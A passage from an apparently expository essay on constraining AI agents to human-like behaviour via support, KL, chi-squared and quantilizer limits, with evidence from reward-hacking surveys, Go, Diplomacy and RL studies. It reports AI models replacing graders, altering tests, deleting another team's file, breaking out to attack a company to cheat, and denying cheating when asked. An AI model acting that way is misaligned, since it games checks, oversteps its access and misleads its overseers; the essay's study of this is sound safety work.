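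The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of state dimensions grows. With n dimensions, total regret over T steps grows like T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), so with ten dimensions, halving the average regret takes about four million times as many steps. As with any estimate of support, someone also has to choose how to measure the distance between states.

### Would a person have cheated that way?

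The first premise of the safety argument can also be checked against smaller failures, such as the many well-documented cases of AI systems gaming their rewards. If these mostly involve strategies that no human would use, the restriction would stop most of them.

The restriction can clearly rule out some strategies that exploit flaws in a simulator. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that designs solar panel structures, while a physics simulator scored each design by the energy it collected. The first winners were about four times as efficient as a flat panel because some of their panels floated in mid-air. After the team required every panel to connect to the ground, the search found slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. Rounding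 errors in the simulator let light pass through them. No engineer would propose either design for a roof, but each line of the program was probably ordinary code, so only a restriction on whole designs would have excluded them.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such accounts, many from older reinforcement learning systems. In one, a network had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. It hid the details of each photograph in the map as a faint pattern that people can't see, and used the pattern to rebuild the photograph. In another, agents playing StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemies, so they let the enemies' shields recover to damage them again. After the designers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

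Some of the famous cases are closer to human behavior. In one, a boat in a racing game went in circles hitting the same three targets, and scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Many people also collect easy points in games instead of playing as the designers intended. Whether the boat's strategy was within the demonstrators' support depends on whether they were trying to win the race.

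The 2025 and 2026 cases involving language models look much more like human cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI's o3 replaced the program that graded its answers with one that always gave full marks. METR found o3 gaming the reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks.

The most detailed breakdown is in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen Team reports an automated review of how one of its language models behaved on programming tasks. In 30% of runs the model fitted its code to the tests it could see, and in 21% it searched the project's saved history, where the fix might be recorded. It wrote code with the grader in mind in 9%, tampered with the testing software in 8%, looked up a fix elsewhere in 7%, retrieved a finished solution in 4% and altered the tests themselves in 4%. These behaviours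 can overlap. Runs that fitted the visible tests succeeded 52% of the time, against 60% overall. A lazy or dishonest programmer could do any of the seven, so the restriction may not rule them out.

Other surveys have similar findings. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 leading models on security exercises and found cheating in 37% of the passes, mostly of familiar kinds such as looking up published solutions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on similar tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, cites an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs by one Claude model, which attributed 63% of the successes to retrieving a known solution.

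Two of Rogero's cases are harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Criminals often break into companies, but an employee taking a test would not, so whether the restriction rules this out depends on who the demonstrator is. Some versions of ChatGPT also mentioned goblins far too often, because a reward model meant to encourage a nerdy personality gave higher scores to replies that mentioned them. Anyone might mention a goblin, so a support constraint would not have prevented this.

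The table sorts these cases by whether anyone would do the same thing and whether a careful professional would. Some entries are debatable.

| Case | Would anybody do it? | Would a careful professional? |
|---|---|---|
| Design a roof with floating solar panels | No | No |
| Hide a photograph in a map's faint noise | No | No |
| Circle for points in a boat race | Yes | Not if trying to win |
| Write code that only passes the visible tests | Yes | Rarely |
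| Replace the grading program | Yes | No |
| Copy a published fix | Yes | Yes, often |
| Break into a company to get test answers | Yes | No |
| Mention a goblin | Yes | Yes |

A limit based on everybody's support blocks only the strategies in the first two rows. A limit based on careful professionals' support would block several more, if anyone could estimate that support accurately. It would still allow the copying, which is ordinary practice in programming and was cheating only because the exercise was a test.

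Language-model agents, then, now cheat mostly in ways that humans do. This is probably because they learned from human writing, which is full of shortcuts, and because people also cheat on these kinds of tasks. Inhuman kinds of cheating are still common where a search works against a simulator, as with the solar panels. In BSPO's experiments, the reward model misjudged unsupported responses more often, which also suggests that proxies are least reliable when the behaviour is unfamiliar.

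The evidence comes mostly from programming and security tasks, and the reviewers were looking for kinds of cheating they already knew. They may have mistaken a strategy that no human has thought of for a legitimate success. The share of inhuman cases, which the restriction is meant to stop, could therefore be higher than the surveys suggest.

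## Which dangerous strategies can be carried out with ordinary human actions?

A support constraint can't prevent an AI from copying harmful actions that people take, even rare ones. The AI could also combine ordinary actions into a plan nobody would make, or repeat a harmless action so many times that it becomes harmful.

### Rare misconduct made common

People lie to customers, falsify records and sabotage colleagues. When such an act earns the highest proxy reward, an AI under a strict support constraint does it every time. The helpdesk AI, for example, told a lie in every conversation that a worker would tell in only one conversation out of 10,000.

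AI agents already differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure this, averaging the results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports more of the tracker's results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

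*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

A hurried engineer might cheat in the same way. All these models learned from human writing, so each is probably capable of it, yet the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. A support constraint does not limit how often an agent cheats if cheating is within the support. None of these models was under such a constraint, so the figures don't show how a constrained agent would behave. Without a human rate on the same tasks, nobody can tell which models cheat more than people do.

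Real rates of cheating may also be higher than measured ones. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests without prompting any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the runs may miss some cases.

### How much a density cap helps

A density constraint limits how much more common the AI can make an act, though a KL limit does this poorly for rare acts. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence instead:

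χ²(π||β) = the average under π of (π/β − 1).

An action that the AI takes a thousand times as often as people do counts as 6.9 in the average that defines the KL divergence and as 999 in the average that defines the χ² divergence.

The table shows the highest rate at which an AI could commit an act under each of three limits, given how often people commit it. The strict support constraint would allow 100% in every row.

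| Human rate | KL at most 1 nat | χ² at most 1 | At most 10 times the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 40% | 100% |
| 1% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 15.5% | 1% | 0.1% |

The columns aren't equally strict overall, so the values are best compared within each column. When the act becomes a thousand times rarer among people, the KL ceiling falls by a factor of about 4, the χ² ceiling by 40 and the ratio cap by 1,000.

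None of these limits does much to prevent common misconduct such as cutting corners. If one programmer in ten writes code that passes only the visible tests, a tenfold cap lets the AI do it every time. Density caps work well against fraud or sabotage, which few people commit.

### Choosing and filtering the demonstrators

Engineers could also remove misconduct from the demonstrations, though this helps much more in combination with a threshold or a cap. Suppose 1% of the replies in a log are dishonest, and reviewers find and delete nine in ten of them, leaving about 0.1%. Under a strict support constraint, the AI is still allowed to lie in every conversation, because 0.1% is above zero. With a threshold of 0.5%, the same filtering rules out lying. With a tenfold cap, it lowers the maximum rate of lying from 10% to 1%.

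The lies that remain after filtering are the ones that reviewers missed. If the proxy reward comes from similar reviewers, or from a model trained on their judgements, these lies will tend to score well, and the optimiser will favour them.

Excluding people instead of single replies helps with part of this problem, because reviewers who catch a worker in one lie and drop all her replies also drop the lies they missed. But they lose her good ideas too, and a sufficiently strict rule leaves few demonstrators. A worker may also have a clean record only because she knew somebody was recording her.

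Some actions, such as copying a published fix, are hard to filter out because they are wrong only in some contexts. Deleting every example would remove a useful habit, but if they all stay, the AI can copy a fix during a test.

### Ordinary steps in an extraordinary order

A plan can be very unusual even if none of its steps are. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and 5% of the people who reach each step would take it. Every step passes a 1% threshold, but the probability that a person takes all twenty is 0.05^20, or about 10^−26, so nobody has ever done it or is likely to. An AI that always follows the plan has a KL divergence of about 60 nats from the human, because each step adds ln 20, or about 3 nats.

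A step-by-step threshold misses dangerous strategies made up of ordinary actions because it compares each step only with what people do in the current situation, however the AI got there. By the tenth step the AI may be in a situation that only one person in ten trillion would have reached, and the threshold still allows any step that 1% of people would take from there.

How much of the plan gets through depends on the limit:

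| Limit | Highest frequency of the plan |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 1% on each step | Every time |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 on each step | One in a million |
| KL budget of 10 nats for the whole sequence | About 17% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 on whole plans | One in 10^25 |

The step-by-step quantilizer can raise the probability of each step from 5% to 50%, which over 20 steps makes the plan 10^20 times as common as it was among people. The KL budget also performs badly because it limits only the average divergence, so the AI can diverge from the human by 60 nats on about one occasion in six and copy the human on the rest. Only a cap on the whole plan's probability ratio keeps the plan about as rare as it was among people.

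If an imitator judges each step without considering the earlier ones, an engineer can't tell from the step probabilities how unusual the whole plan is. Suppose each step of a twenty-step plan has a probability of 5%. The same 5% of people might take all twenty steps, which gives the plan a probability of 5%. Or a different 5% might take each step, so that nobody carries out the whole plan.

If the imitator takes the history into account, the first few steps of a plan can make the rest of it likely. Suppose that one person in a million would follow the plan deliberately, while everybody else takes each step 5% of the time. Each step the AI takes multiplies the odds that the actions come from a deliberate planner by 20. After five steps the odds have risen by a factor of 3.2 million, and the imitator gives the sixth step a probability of about 77%. The negative log probability of the whole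 plan is about 14 nats instead of 60, because the imitator gives the whole plan a probability of about one in a million.

### What a limit on whole plans costs

Applying the limit to plans takes more than a simple threshold on a plan's probability, which fails here for the same reason that it fails on long texts. If a worker has three equally likely ordinary options at every step, any particular day of sixty steps has a probability of about 2 × 10^−29, lower than that of the extraordinary twenty-step plan.

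A ratio cap avoids this problem because it limits the AI's probability for the plan relative to the human's, however small both are. But applying it requires generating whole plans. A quantilizer over plans would draw perhaps a hundred complete plans from the imitator, rank them by proxy reward and pick one at random from the top ten. Each plan also has to include responses to other people's reactions. Otherwise the AI has to replan, and a new tenfold allowance each time would multiply as it does for single steps.

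The plans also come from an imitator, so they inherit its errors. These errors matter more for long plans, because there are fewer human examples of such plans to learn from.

### Limiting where the AI ends up

Engineers can limit the situations the AI reaches instead of judging the route it takes. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with the **occupancy measure**, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. They compare the AI's occupancy measure with that of a base policy, which plays the role of β.

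A clear example is a simulated diabetes patient. The AI doses insulin, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. It learns to give slightly less than the base policy each time. Each dose is close to a normal one, so a penalty on unusual actions is small, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual states detects this drift directly.

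They also prove that this weakness is general. For almost any penalty on the average divergence between action distributions, there is a problem in which some policy beats the base policy on the penalised score but does worse on the true reward. For example, a job might begin in a good state that the AI can leave only once, for a bad state that the proxy reward favours. Each step counts 1% less than the one before. With this weighting, a base policy that leaves with probability 1% per step spends about half its time in the good state, and a policy that leaves with probability 2% spends about a third. The two differ by only 0.004 nats per step in the good state. Making the job longer and the leaving rates proportionally smaller shrinks this difference towards zero but leaves the proxy's gain and the loss in true reward unchanged, so the gain eventually outweighs any fixed penalty on the average.

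But the total divergence over the whole stay is about 0.2 nats, however long the job is. This fits Cohen and colleagues' advice to track the total KL divergence rather than the average per step. A limit on the total also limits how far the distribution of states can diverge at any moment, because the state depends on the sequence so far, and grouping sequences by the state they end in can't increase the divergence.

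The positive result needs an assumption about the proxy. It must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Call the correlation ρ, and measure all gains over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ],

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.25. If the AI needed a χ² of 4 to get the same proxy gain, the formula would guarantee only that it does no more than 0.5 worse than the base policy. The result covers only policies that never reach a state and action that the base policy never reaches, since χ² is infinite for any other. So it has a support constraint built into it, on where the AI goes as well as on what it does there.

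Laidlaw and colleagues tested five settings. In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers and earn reward for the average speed of all the cars, a proxy for the true aim of short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up the motorway but leaves the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. Each second of the blockade is fairly ordinary, because a driver who has already stopped will often stay stopped for another second. In the pandemic simulator, the AI sets the level of lockdown, and its proxy reward leaves out the political consequences. In a toy gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. Another setting is a language model trained on human preferences.

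The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better throughout. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
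| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every kind of penalty prevented the disasters in the second row, but the AI's gain over the base policy varied. In the glucose task, the AI gained nothing with penalties on actions, while the χ² penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap to an AI trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the same χ² penalty closed only 11% of the gap, and a penalty on states alone did better (−10.24 with KL). In the traffic task, though, the χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18, hardly better than the base policy. In theory, limiting states alone works only if the reward doesn't depend on the action.

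These figures slightly overstate how well the penalties work, because each row shows the best of several penalty strengths. A designer who can't see the true reward can't be sure of picking the best strength, although penalties on states also worked over a wider range of strengths. Everything but the language model ran in a simulator, where an AI can visit a bad state during training without hurting anybody.

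### What a limit on states misses

Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so engineers have to estimate them. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the states and actions the AI visits from those the base policy visits, and turn its output into a penalty. They alternate between updating this network and updating the AI's policy network. Like density models, the second network can be wrong about states it rarely encountered in training, and an optimiser benefits from its errors.

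Someone also has to choose what the state includes, such as whether it counts the refunds the AI has issued that night. Each added quantity catches more strange plans but requires more data to establish what is normal.

Some harm leaves no trace in the state. If a customer believes a lie and goes away satisfied, the records look the same as if the fault had been repaired. The lie can be prevented by limiting how often the AI tells it, but not by limiting which states the AI reaches.

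Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a chatbot that only writes text, the KL divergence is the same whether it is measured over actions or states, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Their language model experiment therefore compared only penalties on actions. The χ² penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, and the KL penalty raised it to 16.81. With neither penalty, the true reward was 9.16. The gap between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between KL runs. They expect the action and state divergences to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, because many different sequences of actions can then lead to the same state.

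### Scale and speed

An action that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when a million copies of an AI do it. A shopper can ask a shop to hold an item until tomorrow without causing trouble, but if a million copies of a shopping assistant each do this, the shop has nothing left to sell. Checking each copy's whole plan would not catch the problem, because each plan is a single ordinary request.

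Even an AI that imitates people perfectly can do more harm than they do, because it acts more often. Suppose a hundred helpdesk workers each have a hundred conversations a day and lie in one of every 10,000. Together they tell one lie a day. An AI that has ten million conversations a day and lies at the same rate tells a thousand. To tell only one, it would have to lie a thousand times less often than people do. A quantilizer doesn't guarantee that, because its cap on the rate of lying, β/q, is never below the human rate. A KL limit doesn't either, because an exact copy of the human has zero KL divergence and so always meets the limit.

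Density constraints do help with one part of the problem, the tendency of copies to act alike. If people hear a rumour about a bank, a few take their money out and most do nothing. Copies that optimise the same reward under a support constraint will all choose the same action, so they might all withdraw at once. A density constraint preserves some of the human variety. If 1% of human customers would withdraw, capping each action at ten times its human probability limits the share of copies that withdraw to 10%.

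Speed matters because people need time to notice a problem. During her manager's hour-long meeting, a clerk who makes one wrong payment a minute would make 60, while software that makes 100 a second would make 360,000.

People can also exploit this speed on purpose. Someone using AI agents for computer crime doesn't need new kinds of attack if the agents can repeat familiar ones faster and for longer. A support constraint based on people in general would not exclude those attacks, because people already carry them out. Criminals could also download a model with publicly available weights and run it without the constraint.

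Misconduct can also spread between copies that can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their submissions, and in some conditions they were told that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests. That instruction makes cheating tempting, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those who had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

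Vaid's agents weren't under a support constraint, but the same thing could happen to agents that were, because support depends on the situation and people also copy their colleagues. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.5% of workers would cheat unprompted and 20% would do so after seeing a colleague get away with it. A constraint that blocks actions fewer than 1% of workers would take stops every constrained agent from cheating first. But once the others see a single unconstrained agent cheat and get away with it, the same constraint allows them all to cheat. Engineers could compute the permitted actions from a version of the situation with the other agents' work removed, but this would also prevent the agents from learning good methods from each other.

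### Which limits cover which route

| Route to harm | Threshold on each step | Ratio cap on each step | Ratio cap on whole plans | Limit on total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct that few people commit | Yes, if its rate is below ε | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Misconduct that many people commit | No | No | No | Partly |
| Ordinary steps in an extraordinary order | No | Partly | Yes | Only if the plan needs volume |
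| Harmless acts in enormous numbers | No | No | Only if all copies count as one actor | Yes |

A ratio cap on whole plans, measured against carefully chosen demonstrators, guards against the widest range of dangerous strategies. It limits how much more likely the AI is than the demonstrators to carry out any plan, so misconduct and extraordinary plans that are rare among the demonstrators stay rare. Adding a strict support constraint changes nothing, because the cap already rules out plans the demonstrators would never carry out. Adding a probability threshold helps, because it removes rare acts that a cap of ten would allow to become up to ten times as common. Where whole plans are too hard to compare, the practical substitute is a limit on states, combined with a cap on actions to cover harms that leave no trace in the state.

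Strategies that depend on scale need a different kind of limit, such as a cap on how many refunds, messages or transfers all the copies together may make in an hour. Setting such a cap doesn't require estimating what people would do. Another option is to treat all the copies as a single actor and ask whether any demonstrator would send ten million messages in a night. No individual would, but a large company might. If the demonstrator is a company, the answer depends on which company it is, and few companies have enough records of such nights to estimate their support.

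None of these limits rules out common misconduct. If most people who do a job stretch the truth a little, an AI limited to their behaviour may do so every time. Preventing this requires better demonstrators or a reward that penalises dishonesty.

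## What capability is given up?

Restricting an AI to actions the human demonstrator might take can block useful strategies as well as dangerous ones. How much capability is lost depends on how the AI would have outperformed people, which it could do in three ways. It could be more reliable, always taking the best of the human's own actions when she takes it only sometimes. It could combine steps that people do take into a whole that nobody has put together. Or it could invent a step that no person would take.

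The helpdesk AI that refunds and phones every customer is more reliable than the worker it learned from. An example of recombination would be the AI combining a billing clerk's check with a technician's diagnosis to settle, in one reply, a dispute that usually passes through three departments. The table shows the gains that remain possible under two of the limits discussed so far.

| Gain over people | Threshold on each step | Ratio cap on whole plans |
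|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes, if the best action is above ε | Yes on short tasks, partly on long ones |
| Recombination | Yes, if every step is above ε | Hardly at all |
| Invention | No | No |

### Reliability on long tasks

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a worker gets each one right 90% of the time. She makes ten mistakes in an average job and finishes without any about once in 38,000 jobs. An AI with a support threshold on each step can take the right action all 100 times if the proxy reward scores right actions above wrong ones. Its finished job is then better than almost all of hers, even though she usually takes each of the same steps.

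A ratio cap on whole plans guards against more dangerous strategies than a limit on single steps does, but it gives up much of this gain. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 over whole jobs picks from the best tenth of her jobs, which still contain about five mistakes each. Lowering q to 0.0001 brings the average below one mistake, but a fraud that workers commit in one job in a million could then happen in one in a hundred.

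The loss of capability is small when tasks are short. If the job had ten steps, the demonstrator would finish it without a mistake 35% of the time, and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so every time.

### A rare move in Go

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained to predict human moves, estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. The board had about 325 empty points, so a random move would have landed there about thirty times as often.

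By this estimate, humans would play move 37, but very rarely. A strict support rule would allow it, but such a network gives every legal move some probability, so the rule would allow any legal move. A threshold of 0.001 would exclude move 37, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would play it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The helpdesk worker's lie, in the earlier example, also had a probability of 1 in 10,000, so no rule based only on probabilities can allow the move and forbid the lie. The cases differ because AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its developers wanted, while the helpdesk AI was rewarded for a score that a lie could raise.

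AlphaGo found the move because the human-trained network only guided its search towards moves people play, and the network's influence on any one move faded as the search examined that move more often. Professionals have since taken up moves that Go programs found, so a threshold on a network trained on their recent games would probably allow more of those moves. But a program under a threshold could not have introduced professionals to them.

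AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, used no human games. Given only the rules, it started from random play and improved by playing itself. A search looked ahead from each position, and the network learned to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The same kind of network trained on human games was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

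This comparison measures how much capability a program loses by copying people, which is probably more than it would lose under a support constraint. A constrained program could still search for the best of the moves that people play, and the experiment doesn't show how strong such a program would be.

### Diplomacy, where playing like people helps

Go is a special case because it has two players and one player's win is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in such games, self-play can find a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play has no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation, where there may be countless workable conventions and people use only a few of them. For example, an AI that developed its own language through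 self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Diplomacy mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres and give their orders at the same time. In the version Bakhtin and colleagues studied, players may not talk and can signal only through their moves. An earlier program, DORA, learned this game from scratch. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

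Their own agents search for good moves on each turn under a KL penalty towards a policy trained to imitate human players. This policy takes the place of β in the earlier KL-penalty formula. During the search, the agents model players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, and use a small λ for their own moves.

Two versions of the agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

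The earlier work behind this method compares a support limit with a density penalty more directly. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the search considered only up to 30 of the most likely moves for each player under a network trained on human games, which is effectively a support constraint. Adding a small KL penalty (λ = 0.001) raised the score by about 5% and the accuracy of predicting human moves by about 6%, compared with search without the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitation network did and still scored much higher.

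Being more human-like made the agent stronger, even when it was choosing among moves that were already plausible for a human. The opponents in those score tests were copies of the imitation network, which favours agents that expect human-like play, but the tournament against real people supports the same conclusion. This probably also holds for other work in which people have to anticipate what the AI will do, such as negotiating or working in a team, but it doesn't hold for Go.

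### Do language models go beyond their starting point?

For language models, the most relevant evidence comes from a dispute about ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a base model on problems whose answers a program can check. The dispute is over whether this training lets the model solve problems the base model couldn't, or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. If it mostly improves reliability, confining a trained model to what its base model might write would give up little capability.

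This is limited evidence about human support because the reference is a base model rather than a human, and because "support" here means the set of questions a model can answer rather than the set of actions it might take. Two models can have the same support in this sense while writing completely different solutions.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. In repeated attempts at 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. For two problems, the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to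 write.

The proposed explanation is that training can reinforce only what the model samples. Nearly all its samples resemble the base model's, and the few that don't are mostly nonsense and receive no reward. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model however many attempts they were given.

Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. They defined a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which it gives at least one verified answer within a fixed number of attempts. In the comparisons below, that number was between 1,024 and 8,192 per question, depending on the subject and model size. Each question falls into one of four groups.

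| Trained model | Both models solve it | Gained in training | Lost in training | Neither solves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, lost 175 questions and gained 48. Random variation would produce about as many gains as losses, so this is a real decline. Losses exceeded gains for every model tested, but chance could easily explain the 23 losses and 16 gains in the last row.

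Reliability still improved a great deal. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its base model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. In a few kinds of puzzle, the trained model did better than the base model at every number of attempts tested.

The measurement has some weaknesses. A question with no success in 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,700. The checkers often look only at the final answer, so a lucky guess can count as a solution, and one becomes more likely over thousands of attempts. ProRL's base model had also learned from a larger AI's answers, so it did not imitate only human text.

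The losses don't seem to follow from staying close to the base model. Wu and colleagues prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, the exact solution to a reward with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below 1. That policy therefore does at least as well as the base model at any number of attempts. Real training only approximates that solution. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to one of their runs, first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. The losses therefore come from a flaw in the training method, which neither a KL penalty nor, presumably, a support constraint would fix.

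### Old skills in new combinations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim that reinforcement learning teaches models new skills by combining old ones. They also argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks that the base model already does well.

One experiment tested whether a model could learn to combine skills, using functions that change one string of letters into another. The model first learned each function separately, then practised problems that applied one function to the output of another. It learned to solve combinations it hadn't practised, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task whose single steps the model already knew. Neither reinforcement learning on the separate functions alone nor training the model to predict the same data token by token produced this ability.

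Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could follow the change in more detail because they knew all of the model's earlier training data. They trained a small model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules, then rewarded only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single rewrites. Later it began to merge several rewrites into one valid step and to reuse these merged steps. In a similar test, a larger pretrained model had to simplify logic circuits. After training, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

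A limit on single steps may still restrict recombination when the model merges steps. If the model writes three rewrites as one step, the result is a step the reference rarely produces, so a threshold could exclude it even though every part is ordinary.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports that no new strategies emerged. The task was arithmetic with relabelled numbers, which can be solved by working forwards from the starting value or backwards from the result. On harder problems, models that had learned only the forward method stalled at about 60%, and those that had learned only the backward method at about 50%. Models that had seen both methods learned to pick the right one for each problem and passed 95%.

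Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw models get better at chaining steps, but they call this improving a known strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. The label doesn't matter for a support constraint. If each step is likely under the reference, a limit on single steps allows the chain, but a cap on whole answers mostly doesn't.

Models recombine skills better on some tasks than on others. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models that practised only three-step chains scored about 40 points higher on unseen chains with reinforcement learning than with supervised training alone. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model writing programs to simulate moving objects went from almost no success to 60–70% on unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity. *OMEGA* (2025) found that gains on separate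 mathematical skills carried over only weakly to problems that combined them.

Both 2025 papers found success rates near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively new approach. They tested small models with modest training budgets, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do now.

### When rare means too little training

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) use a simple puzzle to show that whether training finds a rare action depends on how much training there is. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best choice is to try the hammer. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million written games, so they could control how often players switched tools in the training data.

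Their reinforcement learning compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle. The model learns to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, so the researchers could use the base model to estimate, before training, how many such groups a run would contain. The model had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 of these groups, a 50% chance with 35 and a 90% chance with 80.

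When the written games showed the switch in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level. A threshold that excludes such an action gives up no capability while the budget is too small to find the action anyway. As budgets grow, the threshold starts to give up capability, but it also starts to protect against rare exploits, which a larger budget makes easier to find.

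When the AI learned to switch during a run, it usually did so for all nine chest-and-tool rules at once. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule for which the AI had never tried the hammer in training. So keeping an AI's training attempts within the human's support doesn't guarantee that its later behaviour will stay there, and the limit must also apply when the AI is in use.

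Adding demonstrations is an alternative to loosening the limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first found problems a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed it a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of these, then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few well-chosen demonstrations might similarly expand what a support-constrained AI can do. But people would have to supply them, which is hard for problems no person can solve.

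### What mathematical discovery suggests

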